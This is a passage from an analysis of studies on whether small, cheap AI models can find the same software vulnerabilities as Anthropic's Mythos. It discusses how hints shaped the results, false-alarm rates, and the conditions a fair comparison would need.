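In response to Anthropic's announcement, Fort objected that much cheaper models can recognise the same flaws. Mythos had found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. Fort gave eight models the relevant function, and all eight spotted the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model, GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole problem and another got part of the way, but the others missed essential steps.

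The usual reply is that Fort had already done much of the searching by choosing the code. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compares the models' task to picking a needle out of two pieces of straw instead of a haystack. In Gowers's terms, pointing to one function out of 10,000 is a hint of about 13 bits. Fort acknowledges that his models also often received hints about what to consider, so their results are an upper limit on how well they would do in an unaided search.

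False alarms are a further problem. When Fort ran six of the models three times each on a corrected version of the FreeBSD function, 12 of the 18 runs still flagged a vulnerability. Scanning 10,000 functions with a cheap model, at 2,000 tokens each, would cost about $2. But if only one function were flawed and the model wrongly flagged two thirds of the rest, a specialist who spent half an hour on each false alarm would need over 3,000 hours to dismiss them. The true rate of false alarms might be lower, because most code resembles the flawed function less closely than the corrected version does.

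GPT-OSS-120b raised no false alarms in its three runs, which supports Fort's case, though three runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 50%. Fort also argues that a good system narrows the search automatically, as Anthropic's does by ranking files. This is a fair point, but Anthropic's system was not told which file contained the flaw.

AISLE then tested whether small models could find flaws without being told where to look. *System Over Model* reports that a simple program using these models to scan whole codebases repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw. The program also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed, but only unconfirmed candidates in OpenBSD. These results weaken the reply more for straightforward flaws like FreeBSD's than for subtle ones like OpenBSD's. But the FreeBSD flaw was already public, so AISLE knew what a successful search should find.

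### A fair test

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* gave models an entire file instead of one function and ran each model eight times. The prompt still told them to find "the vulnerability", which revealed that the file contained one. Semgrep argues that a comparison should include false alarms, time, cost and consistency, since a model that needs ten attempts may still be worthwhile if each costs a tenth as much.

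A fair test would hold the following fixed:

- **Code:** every searcher gets the same version of the whole project, including parts with no known flaws.
- **Knowledge:** nobody receives hints, and no model's training data includes the flaws.
- **Budget:** the limit covers failed runs and the human time spent checking reports.
- **Judging:** the project's maintainers apply one standard without knowing who sent each report.

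Anthropic's internal comparison meets some of these conditions. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points (places where a program accepts input) in open-source projects and graded the worst crash the model could cause. Mythos reached the most severe of five levels on ten targets, while the earlier Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 never got beyond the third. This is better evidence than the age of any flaw that Mythos is more capable than its predecessors, although Anthropic ran the test itself.

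The August comparison on curl had independent judges, but AISLE didn't publish its number of runs or its costs. Mythos found nothing, but it had searched curl before, so it could find only flaws that remained after the maintainers had dealt with its earlier reports. AISLE might not have publicised the comparison if its own search had found nothing.

None of these tests included people, and a human baseline would help here as much as for the lists of open problems. Someone could choose old code that no AI system had examined, then spend $20,000 on having specialists search one copy and $20,000 on having a model search another.
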